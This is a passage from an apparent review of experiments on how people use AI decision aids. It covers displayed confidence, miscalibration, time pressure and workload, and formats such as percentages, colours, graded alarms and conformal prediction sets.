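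One group saw confidence figures centred on the middle of the scale, typically above 50% for correct answers and below 50% for wrong ones. A second group saw the same pattern shifted upwards (overconfidence), and a third saw it shifted downwards (underconfidence). The fourth group saw a reversed scale, where high confidence usually meant a wrong answer.

| Display | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
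|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who saw overconfident confidence figures eventually judged as well as those who saw standard ones. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers use the curve introduced earlier, in which b is a person's general trust in the aid and w is her sensitivity to differences in confidence. After each trial, both values change in proportion to her surprise:

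new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the displayed confidence, v is the accuracy she expected at that confidence, and g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rates α_b and α_w vary from person to person and with whether the AI was right.

The model's estimates for a typical beginner are b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so she expects an answer marked 90% to be right 89% of the time and one marked 50% to be right 65% of the time. If the AI then gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, based on the overconfident group's average learning rates after an error (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w). This single error lowers her trust along the whole scale, to 82% at a displayed 90% and 55% at a displayed 50%. Confident answers that prove right mainly raise w, which makes her distinguish more sharply between high and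 low figures. By the fiftieth trial, b had fallen to −1.9 on average in this group and w had risen to almost 3.

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The estimated w of these participants ended near zero, so they had in effect stopped using the displayed confidence. Participants who learned the reversed scale had adjusted w much faster, with a learning rate after errors of 0.50 compared with 0.015. Reversed confidence does occur outside this experiment, for example in the language models that received two agreeing false passages. An operator who has learned over months of normal use that high confidence is a good sign would probably find a reversal even harder to accept than a newcomer to a 50-trial experiment.

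Participants succeeded with the overconfident scale in large part because the displayed confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The published distributions imply that in this group an answer marked 90% was right more than 99% of the time, while an answer marked 60% was right about 1% of the time. Participants needed only to find the dividing line, at about 75%, and accept everything above it. The AUROC was above 0.99, so an ideal observer could score 97%. By comparison, the language models in the previous section had AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.68, even with only the correct passage.

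Operators learn far less from outcomes with an ordinary aid. Suppose answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time. After 20 such answers with known outcomes, the standard error of the observed accuracy is ten points, so the 20-point error is only just detectable. The operator must also learn how accurate the aid is at other confidence levels, and Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder.

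The mapping from confidence to accuracy also never changed during the experiment. If an operator's sensors work well on some days and badly on others, a correction she has learned can cause errors. Someone with the values that the overconfident group reached, about −1.9 for b and 2.8 for w, would expect an answer marked 60% to be right 32% of the time. If the display then switched to the standard scale, such answers would be right about 96% of the time, and she would reject most of them until she learned from new feedback. To adjust without this delay, she would have to know that conditions had changed and remember a separate correction for each condition, which no group in the experiment had to do.

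### The operator's own confidence

Displayed confidence also appears to influence how sure people are of their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), who also ran the city-photograph study, asked 270 people to judge from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 judgments alone, 40 with an aid and 40 alone again, and stated their confidence in each. The aid was right in 80% of cases, and its confidence averaged 80%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

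During the second stage, participants' confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the aid's 80%. They gave those answers before seeing the aid's answer to the same question, so the influence came from earlier cases. The shift occurred whether the aid advised them, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched. For people who received no feedback on their accuracy, it persisted into the third stage, after the aid had gone. For those who received feedback, the shift was weaker, and by the third stage the distance between their confidence and 80% no longer differed clearly from that in the first stage.

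In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were less confident than the aid but already more confident than their own accuracy justified, so moving closer to the aid's 80% confidence worsened their calibration. For the 25 who were overconfident and also more confident than the aid, moving closer to 80% improved calibration. When the aid acted as an adviser, people with poorly calibrated confidence in themselves rejected its correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions. These correlations were modest, at 0.34 and −0.22 respectively.

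The experiment does not fully prove that the aid caused the change. Everyone saw an aid with an average confidence of 80%, and there was no group without an aid. Li and colleagues conclude that the aid did not simply make everyone more confident, because some people's confidence fell towards 80% while others' rose. But unusually high or low confidence tends to move towards the middle when it is measured again, with or without an aid. The stages also used different questions, which the researchers did not match for difficulty. A stronger test would show some participants an aid that averages 60% and others one that averages 90%, and check whether the two groups' own confidence diverges.

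Participants' confidence in their final decisions, after they had seen the aid's advice, was even closer to the aid's. Its average was typically within 3 points of 80%, compared with 8 points for their first answers. This can be reasonable, since someone who usually follows an aid that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of the result. But an organisation would be wrong to treat that person's confidence as independent evidence. Suppose the coastguard's patrol desk starts from even odds and receives a flag for which the aid displays 80% and the analyst also states 80%. Together, the two judgments would justify 94% if they were independent. If the analyst has only adopted the aid's figure, the correct probability is still 80%, and a desk that used 94% would be counting the same evidence twice.

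## Experiments with operators under time pressure and heavy workload

Operators often can't take their time, unlike the lay people in the experiments on miscalibrated figures. Researchers have therefore also tested pilots, military cadets and pathologists on tasks with tight time limits or competing demands.

### Pilots with an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, and a pilot who discovers it while descending towards a runway has little time to respond. McGuirl and Sarter tested a decision aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and deal with ice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw a display of its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

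The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite actions, so a pilot who has treated the wrong one must quickly reverse her response. A first response can fail because the pilot followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice, so the reversals are only indirect evidence of how pilots handled the aid's errors.

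The same pilots also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the other group had been told its overall reliability. Watching the confidence rise and fall may have taught them more about the aid than a single figure did.

The benefit probably came from discrimination, meaning that the display separated approaches where the aid was more reliable from those where it was less reliable. A single overall figure can be just as well calibrated, but it can't separate them. For example, if an aid is right on 90% of one half of the approaches and 50% of the other half, it is right 70% of the time overall. A pilot who is right 65% of the time on each half without the aid, and who knows only the overall figure, does best by always following the aid, which makes her right 70% of the time. If the display shows 90% and 50%, she can follow the aid on the first half and her own judgment on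 the second, and be right 77.5% of the time.

McGuirl and Sarter compared a changing confidence figure with a fixed one. They did not compare accurate figures with inaccurate ones, so their result does not show what happens if ice also corrupts the aid's inputs and the display stays at 90%. They also did not compare levels of workload, so the result does not show whether the display helps more or less as a pilot's workload rises.

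### Three kinds of load

Flying an approach combines several kinds of load, which can change the use of a confidence figure in different ways.

A coastguard analyst with a deadline of ten seconds per flag can read the displayed confidence of 30% but cannot compare the radar image with the transponder log. The figure then has more influence on her decision, whether or not it is correct.

Simultaneous tasks divide an operator's attention. If she has to answer the radio while flags arrive, she may have enough time for each flag but fail to notice that the displayed confidence has dropped from 80% to 30%. A figure she does not notice neither helps her if it is correct nor harms her if it is wrong.

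A decision takes more work when the operator has to check many sources. One flag may come with a radar image, a photograph, a port record and five patrol reports. An aid that combines them saves the operator that work, but the operator cannot easily tell whether it has counted the same report twice.

Heavier load could increase or reduce the harm from a wrong confidence figure, depending on whether the operator still reads it. An experiment on one kind of load does not show which effect other kinds would have.

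### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested short deadlines with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned whether each answer was right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with limits of 10 or 7 seconds and features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the researchers decided at random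 whether it was right.

This experiment expressed confidence in a sentence about the adviser rather than a figure for each answer. A high-confidence adviser was described as extensively tested and trained for the conditions, and a low-confidence one as still being tested and trained. Participants were therefore in a similar position to the pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but they had no number for it.

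| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after high-confidence advice | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after low-confidence advice | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

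The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its 95% intervals are 4.4 to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for the public. The paper gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in its text, but 14% and 23% in its summary statistics, and does not explain the discrepancy. The difference between the groups is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

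The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after high-confidence advice as after low-confidence advice, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as better calibrated trust, since extensive testing is a good reason to believe an adviser. However, the researchers randomised the confidence label separately from whether the advice was right, so responding to the label gave participants no advantage, although they could not have known this.

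It is unknown whether confidence made people follow wrong advice more often. Kahn and colleagues report how often the cadets switched at each confidence level, but they combine right and wrong advice. They also report how often the cadets followed wrong advice, but not separately for each confidence level. The cadets' additional switches after high-confidence advice could therefore have been mostly corrections, mostly errors or an even mixture.

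The study also does not compare the 7-second limit with the 10-second one, so it put people under time pressure without measuring the effect. Its analysis of wrong advice excludes the harder rounds because a fully hidden feature could make the correct answer impossible to verify, but overloaded operators often cannot verify the correct answer either.

### Skill and the following of wrong advice

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would give on a choice between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to keep an answer when an adviser contradicts it. If a cadet is right 77% of the time and the adviser only half the time, the adviser will be right in just 23% of the cases where they disagree, so the cadet has good reason to keep her answer.

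Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but a score based on five practice aircraft is an imprecise measure of skill. For someone who is right 77% of the time, its standard error is 19 percentage points. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets were volunteers from one American institution. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this from their comparison.

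General trust in AI was almost the same in both groups, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. But these scores do not reflect how differently the groups judged AI's accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

The paper reports that "algorithm aversion", its term for rejecting correct AI advice, occurred in 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These percentages probably mix real rejections with cases in which the participant was already right. The paper describes selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the cadet figure is based on 516 trials, about the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. About 258 of these would have had correct advice, and the paper counts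 229 rejections. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, they were already right in about 199 of the 258.

That leaves about 30 real rejections in 59 opportunities, or half. The same calculation for the public gives about 304 in 382, or 80%. These estimates are rough, because first answers may have been less accurate under a time limit than in practice. But they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice, a difference the published percentages would not show.

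### Pathologists with a countdown

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* measured the effect of a deadline. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

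The researchers measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the AI's:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here I is the person's estimate without the AI, A is the AI's estimate, and F is the person's estimate with the AI. A reliance of 0 means that the person kept her original estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the AI's. If her first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and her final estimate is 30%, her reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5.

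Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). In the example, this would move her final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%, so the average effect was small. It was about as large as the drop in reliance on the AI from one experience group to the next, such as from people with five to ten years of experience to those with ten to 15.

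The formula that produced 0.48 and 0.54 does not consider which estimate was right, so neither figure is a rate of over-reliance. Someone who moves halfway towards a good estimate improves her own. A deadline can even make greater reliance sensible, because people whose own estimates have become less accurate have good reason to give more weight to an aid's. Without the AI, the countdown raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, while with the AI it rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points. The smaller increase with the AI could be due to chance.

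The formula also ignores the direction of movement. If the participant in the example says 10% instead of 30%, she has moved away from the AI's estimate, but the formula gives a reliance of 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, the same as if she had said 25%. A second analysis avoids this problem by predicting the final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate. Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the participant's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

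Even this pattern could arise without the pathologists deferring more to the AI. If the countdown only made their first estimates noisier, those estimates would predict their later ones less well, and the analysis could give more weight to the AI's estimate because it contains information about the true percentage. To separate the two explanations, some participants would need to judge the images twice without the AI.

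To count harmful reliance, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI (7%), a person who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer that agreed with it. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. Time pressure increased the average weight people gave the advice, but not the number of correct judgments the advice overturned.

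The average error in these overturned judgments was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

With the AI, changes across the 25% line turned 38 right answers wrong and 29 wrong answers right. Participants' estimates were still closer to the truth on average, so average error can fall while decisions near a threshold get worse.

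The screen showed the AI's estimate, the cells it had detected and example images, but no confidence figure. About half the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest had substantial errors because many images differed from the training images. Participants gave the poor estimates some weight, though less than the good ones. A confidence figure might have helped if it had been lower for the poor estimates, or made matters worse if it had been high for all of them, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

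The countdown also differed from the usual time pressure in pathology, which comes from a large number of specimens. A pathologist with 100 specimens and three hours can spend a few seconds on an easy one and ten minutes on a difficult one, and a confidence display could help her decide which cases need more time. A fixed countdown prevents her from moving time between cases. Earlier research is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

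### Soldiers with an identification aid

Some aids help soldiers tell whether a person in view is friendly. This is a simpler question than the one the pathologists' AI addresses, but it raises a similar problem of confidence. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal to the person, and a working transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a series of Canadian experiments on how people use such aids in simulations.

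As with the coastguard's alerts, the correct confidence that someone who does not reply is an enemy depends on the base rate. Suppose a fifth of friendly transponders fail. If a soldier meets 100 people, half of them enemies and half friends, 50 enemies and 10 friends will not reply, so the chance that someone who does not reply is an enemy is 83%. If only 20 of the 100 are enemies, 20 enemies and 16 friends will not reply, and the chance falls to 56%.

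Soldiers also use their eyes, so one who shoots at someone who has not replied may have relied on the device or recognised an enemy uniform. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands addressed this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how readily they decide to shoot (response bias). The best response bias after no reply is

β = (P(friend | no reply) / P(enemy | no reply)) × (C_fa / C_miss)

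Here C_fa is the penalty for shooting a friend, and C_miss is the penalty for failing to shoot an enemy. β is how strongly the soldier's own observations must favour "enemy" before she shoots. With equal penalties, β is 10/50 = 0.2 in the first example and 16/20 = 0.8 in the second. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as missing an enemy, the values rise to 0.8 and 3.2.

Researchers estimate the β that a person actually uses from two rates: how often she shoots enemies and how often she shoots friends. With the usual assumption that the visual evidence is normally distributed with equal variance,

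β = exp((z_F² − z_H²) / 2)

where z_H and z_F are the two rates converted to positions on the standard normal curve. Suppose that, after no reply, a participant shoots at 95% of enemies and 30% of friends. Then z_H is 1.64, z_F is −0.52 and β is about 0.3. If the best value is 0.8, she relies too much on the missing reply as evidence of an enemy. If the best value is 0.2, she relies on it slightly too little.

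In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was. Telling them its true reliability made their trust and reliance more appropriate. People who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief and reliance were not closely correlated. Bryant concludes that trust links belief and reliance, which is plausible, though correlations alone cannot establish the order of cause and effect.

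A second experiment changed how participants activated the aid and how it reported its result. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability, and found that participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification.

Together with the icing experiment, these results suggest that telling operators an aid's overall reliability helps and that showing its changing confidence helps further. Because the experiments used different tasks and people, they do not show how much each step would improve a particular aid.

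Another experiment in the Canadian project comes closest to testing several sources of information. Participants had to tell friendly soldiers from enemies using the soldiers' uniforms, equipment and behaviour, along with the output of an identification aid. The researchers made some of these cues uncertain, for example by giving friendly soldiers a feature that normally marked an enemy. Participants shot more friendly soldiers as a result, especially when the feature was easy to notice. Because the experiment changed the reliability of cues but not the number of sources, it does not show the effect of having more information than a person can examine.

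Expectation may also change how people act on the same evidence. In a simulated patrol, 28 Canadian reservists who had been warned of a general threat reported more enemies. They did not become significantly better at detecting real enemies, and they mistook friends or civilians for enemies slightly more often. A warning can justify expecting more enemies. But if an aid's confidence already accounts for the threat, a soldier who also lowers her own threshold for reporting an enemy counts the warning twice.

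### Varying load and calibration together

None of these experiments compares accurate and inaccurate confidence figures at different levels of load.

| Experiment | Load | Comparison of confidence or reliability information |
|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Flying and handling ice together, with no reported comparison of workloads | Changing confidence or overall reliability |
| Kahn and colleagues | Deadlines of 7 or 10 seconds, with no separate results | Adviser already tested or still being tested |
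| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Ten-second countdown or none | None |
| Wang and colleagues | No reported comparison of workloads | True reliability disclosed or not |

Only the pathology experiment isolates the effect of a deadline, and it does not display confidence to participants. None of the four experiments varies the number of simultaneous tasks or information sources. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, Spain (2009) studied 115 people who used an aid to search for simulated military targets. This design combines confidence with degraded images, which make a decision harder without necessarily adding more decisions or reducing the time for them, so their effect may differ from that of a heavy workload.

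The missing experiment needs at least four conditions, combining a light or heavy workload with confidence figures that are either calibrated or raised by, say, 15 percentage points. The aid's answers and the ranking of its confidence figures should be the same in all four. If miscalibration lowers participants' accuracy by two percentage points under a light workload and seven under a heavy one, the heavy workload has added five points to the loss. If the loss is smaller under a heavy workload, participants may have stopped reading the display, which researchers could check with eye tracking.

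Such an experiment requires many judgments because it compares two differences. Suppose people are right about 75% of the time and each person judges five cases in each of four conditions, for a total of 20, the number of images the pathologists judged in each round. The experiment would then need about 470 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an additional loss of five percentage points in accuracy. If each person judged 40 cases in each condition, about 59 people would be enough, provided that the effect is similar for everyone. Few studies can recruit 470 pathologists, so longer sessions with fewer experts are more realistic.

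In long sessions, participants who see a calibrated display after an inflated one may continue to distrust it. Researchers can avoid this by showing each participant only one display and varying only the workload, but they would then need more participants. They would also need to withhold the correct answers during the test, or participants might learn to adjust for the inflated figures before the heavy workload begins.

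## Experiments on the form of the display

An aid can show the same confidence in several forms. The coastguard's 30% might appear as a number, a word, a coloured light or the latest point on a falling line, and the analyst has to interpret each form differently.

| Format | What the operator must do | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Compare the number with her action threshold | Reading the number and remembering the threshold |
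| Word, colour or graded alarm | Recognise the level and apply a rule for it | Small, once she knows the rule |
| Trend over time | Judge the latest value and how fast it is changing | Repeated glances, or reading a chart |
| Several highlighted options | Compare their shades and choose one | Grows with the number of options |
| Set of possible answers | Rule out the wrong ones | Grows with the length of the set |

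If each flag's display takes ten seconds longer to read, a queue of 600 flags takes 100 minutes longer, and the analyst can examine 75 files in her shift instead of 100. A more detailed display is worth using only if it improves her decisions by more than those 25 examinations would have.

Effort can also make it reasonable to follow the aid without thinking further. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a person who weighs costs correctly should accept the aid's answer when

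aid's confidence ≥ own chance of being right − λ / (γ + β)

Here λ is the amount deducted for the effort of working out the answer alone, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. With γ = β = 1 and λ = 0.2, someone who is right 80% of the time alone should accept any answer marked 70% or higher. A heavier workload raises λ and lowers that threshold. If the effort includes comparing ten shaded options, an overloaded operator has good reason to take the top one without comparing the rest.

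### Percentages, words and colours

Replacing percentages with words saves reading time but can hide differences that affect the analyst's decision. Suppose the coastguard's aid shows "low" for everything below 33%. Of 200 flags with this label, 100 each have a 10% chance of being a vessel and 100 each have a 30% chance. With percentages and a threshold of 20%, the analyst drops the first hundred and forwards the second, for a loss of 40 + 70 = 110 units. With only the word, she can't tell the two groups apart, and she loses 160 units whether she forwards or drops all 200.

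Two confidence words would be enough for an analyst whose threshold is 20% if the boundary between the words lay there. But that boundary would not suit a colleague with a different threshold, and the analyst could no longer sort flags by confidence within each group.

Very fine differences matter less. The loss from choosing wrongly on one flag is

(C_fa + C_miss) × |p − threshold|

which is 0.1 units at a true probability of 22% and 0.5 at 30%. An analyst who cannot tell 18% from 22% on a colour scale therefore loses little per flag, though the losses add up if many flags lie in that range.

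Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared numbers with colours. They asked 104 people to act as customer-service agents and match ten emails to prepared replies. For each email, an aid ranked eight replies and marked them with either a decimal number or a traffic light. For two of the emails, the aid ranked the correct reply second.

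Overall, people who saw numbers answered 92% of the emails correctly and those who saw lights 91%. The groups differed clearly on three emails, and the researchers describe the display for two of them.

| Top two replies: numbers | Top two replies: lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

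Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light misled people in the first case, while the two yellow lights in the second left the choice to them. The first explanation is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about whether the aid was wrong on that email. In the second case, hiding the difference helped because the higher-ranked reply happened to be wrong. If the figures were calibrated, replies marked 0.57 would be right more often over many emails than those marked 0.43, and hiding the difference would do harm. None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine emails.

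The lights did not make the work feel easier either. Task load, scored from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire, averaged 32 with lights and 27 with numbers, and the difference was not significant.

A doctoral researcher measured how much attention several confidence displays demanded, then tested them in a decision task. The type of display had no effect on trust, and neither trust nor performance differed between people who saw a display and a control group that saw no confidence information. Participants may have ignored the displays and relied on the aid's general reliability instead.

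More elaborate graphics have mixed results. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, report that in Neyedli and colleagues' comparison of displays for the combat identification aid, people used the aid more appropriately when a random mesh pattern showed its reliability than when a pie chart did. They also describe an experiment in which rings showing the likelihood of a target on a simulated sonar did not help people separate targets from noise.

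A percentage display must also show the probability that the operator needs. Du and colleagues had 60 people keep a drifting circle centred while looking for threats in drone photographs, with only one task visible at a time. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately and scored higher when they knew how often its alerts, or its answers overall, were right than when they knew what share of threats and what share of safe scenes it identified correctly. To use those last two figures, a person must combine them with the base rate of threats, which is hard to do during another task.

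### Confidence and diagnosis time

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without the aid, then ten with each of four versions of its display. The first version gave only the aid's answer, and the next three added, in turn, a probability for each class, the tumour's location, and areas of high and low confidence around the tumour. The aid was 81% accurate overall.

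Compared with answers shown without confidence, answers shown with a confidence below 90% lowered trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and increased diagnosis time by about half. Higher confidence had no clear effect on either. A good display should make people spend more time on doubtful cases, but the displayed confidence may not be the only cause of these effects. Images that are difficult for the aid are probably difficult for clinicians too, and all participants went through the conditions in the same order.

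Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020, significant) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675, not significant). These p-values look swapped. As printed, they imply that the first estimate is about 30 times as precise as the second, whereas swapping them makes the two about equally precise. If they are swapped, accuracy fell clearly only with low confidence, as one would expect on harder images, and the result is no longer evidence of over-reliance.

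Stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when the display showed both the probabilities and the tumour's location than when it showed the answer alone, a significant difference. With the probabilities but no location, stress was 0.21 points higher than with the answer alone, which was not significant. Ratings of mental demand did not change clearly in any condition.

### Several highlighted options

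An aid can show its alternatives as well as its best answer. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested this with 135 people who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one of three classifiers and could change their answer. Half of them saw the options shaded green, with darker shades where the classifier's confidence was higher. The others saw only its top answer, always in the same shade of green.

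| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer with shading | Odds of switching answers with shading |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate as people | No significant change | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, these changes in the odds would lower accuracy to 64% with the worst classifier and raise it to 73% with the best. Shading made people switch more often when the advice was poor and less often when it was good, the opposite of what a designer would want. Accuracy with the best classifier still improved, perhaps because the shading helped people see which advice to reject.

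Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that shading did harm with the worst classifier because that classifier's confidence was the most miscalibrated. They cannot confirm this, because the classifiers also differed in accuracy. The shaded display added both alternatives and confidence, so the experiment does not show which of the two affected people's choices.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, divides alerts into levels such as "warning" and "alarm". This lets operators respond directly to the most reliable alerts and check only the doubtful ones.

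One experiment compared binary and graded alarms in a simulated chemical plant, where 60 people ordered chemicals while an alarm system inspected a container every eight seconds. The binary system showed a red light for every suspicious container. The graded system flagged as many containers but showed amber for most and red for only a few, 88% of which were faulty. People who used the graded system trusted it more and did better at both tasks. When participants could also check containers themselves, both groups made better decisions about alerts, but only the binary group did worse at ordering chemicals.

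During 60 practice trials with feedback, participants had learned how reliable each colour was, and its reliability did not change afterwards. If degraded sensors made red alarms right only half the time, the habit of acting on them without checking would cause errors.

In her dissertation on cockpit traffic alerts, Colcombe found that people did worse on tracking and memory tasks when the aid gave more false alarms. Dividing the alerts into levels did not offset this effect.

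Graded alarms did worse than binary ones in part of an experiment on baggage screening. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students search X-ray images for weapons and other forbidden items, with nine seconds per image. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. The table shows what the aid's messages meant at 90% accuracy.

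| Alarm | Message | Images per 100 | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Danger | 34 | 79% |
| Binary | Safe | 66 | 5% |
| Graded | Danger | 27 | 89% |
| Graded | Warning | 7 | 43% |
| Graded | Possible safe | 9 | 22% |
| Graded | Safe | 57 | 2% |

Suppose a screener has time to examine only 16 of these 100 images, and an examination always reveals the correct answer. With the graded alarm, she examines all the "warning" and "possible safe" images and accepts the aid's other answers, which leaves four errors. With the binary alarm, her best option is to examine 16 of the "danger" images, which leaves about seven errors.

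The students did not achieve this benefit. With the 90% reliable aid, their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they separated dangerous from safe baggage, was 1.87 with the graded alarm and about 2.8 with the binary alarm. The aid alone scored 2.56. If misses and false alarms are equally likely, these values correspond to 83%, 92% and 90% correct. Zhou found no significant difference between the alarms at 70 or 80% reliability.

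The result needs repeating because each group had only six people. The graded alarm also had little chance to help in this task, because the fixed time limit, like the pathologists' countdown, kept the students from looking longer at doubtful images, and they had no second task that could use the time they saved.

In Zhou's figures for the graded system, "danger" was right 89% of the time with the best aid but only 69% with the worst. An operator who has learned what "danger" means under good conditions cannot tell from the word that its accuracy has dropped. A percentage could show the drop, but only if it remained calibrated.

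### Sets of possible answers

With conformal prediction, the aid lists more possible answers when it is less certain, and the operator must still choose one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users. An expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is listed is right as often as the list contains it. For a user who picks from the list at random, that accuracy is divided by the number of answers. If a list of five answers contains the right one 95% of the time, the expert is right 95% of the time and the random user 19%. An operator with no time to compare the answers is closer to the random user.

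The analyst also cannot work out what to do from a list alone. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best use of a prediction set is not fully defined, unlike the best use of a calibrated probability. If the coastguard's aid lists "vessel" and "empty sea", the analyst cannot tell whether the chance of a vessel is above 20%.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found a benefit from lists that vary in length, called conformal sets. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: identifying objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. On each task, 50 people had no aid, 50 always saw the aid's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list included the correct answer almost equally often, but the conformal sets contained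 only 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average.

People were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with the fixed lists of three answers. In a follow-up with conformal sets that averaged 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 57%. Conformal sets significantly sped up responses only on the task with names.

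No participant in this experiment saw the aid's top answer with a percentage beside it. That may be a serious omission, because the emotion model's top answer was right 67% of the time, more often than people were with any of the lists. The model alone also did better than people with its help on the task with names.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) divided 600 people into four groups to label images. One group had no aid, and the other three saw either the aid's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidence, or a conformal prediction set. Each person labelled four clean images and 12 corrupted by effects such as blur or snow, choosing from 1,000 possible labels.

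On corrupted images that were easy for the model, the top answer led to the highest accuracy (90%), followed by the top ten (86%) and the sets (80%). The results differed for images that were hard for the model.

| Hard corrupted images | No aid | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of about 30 answers | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
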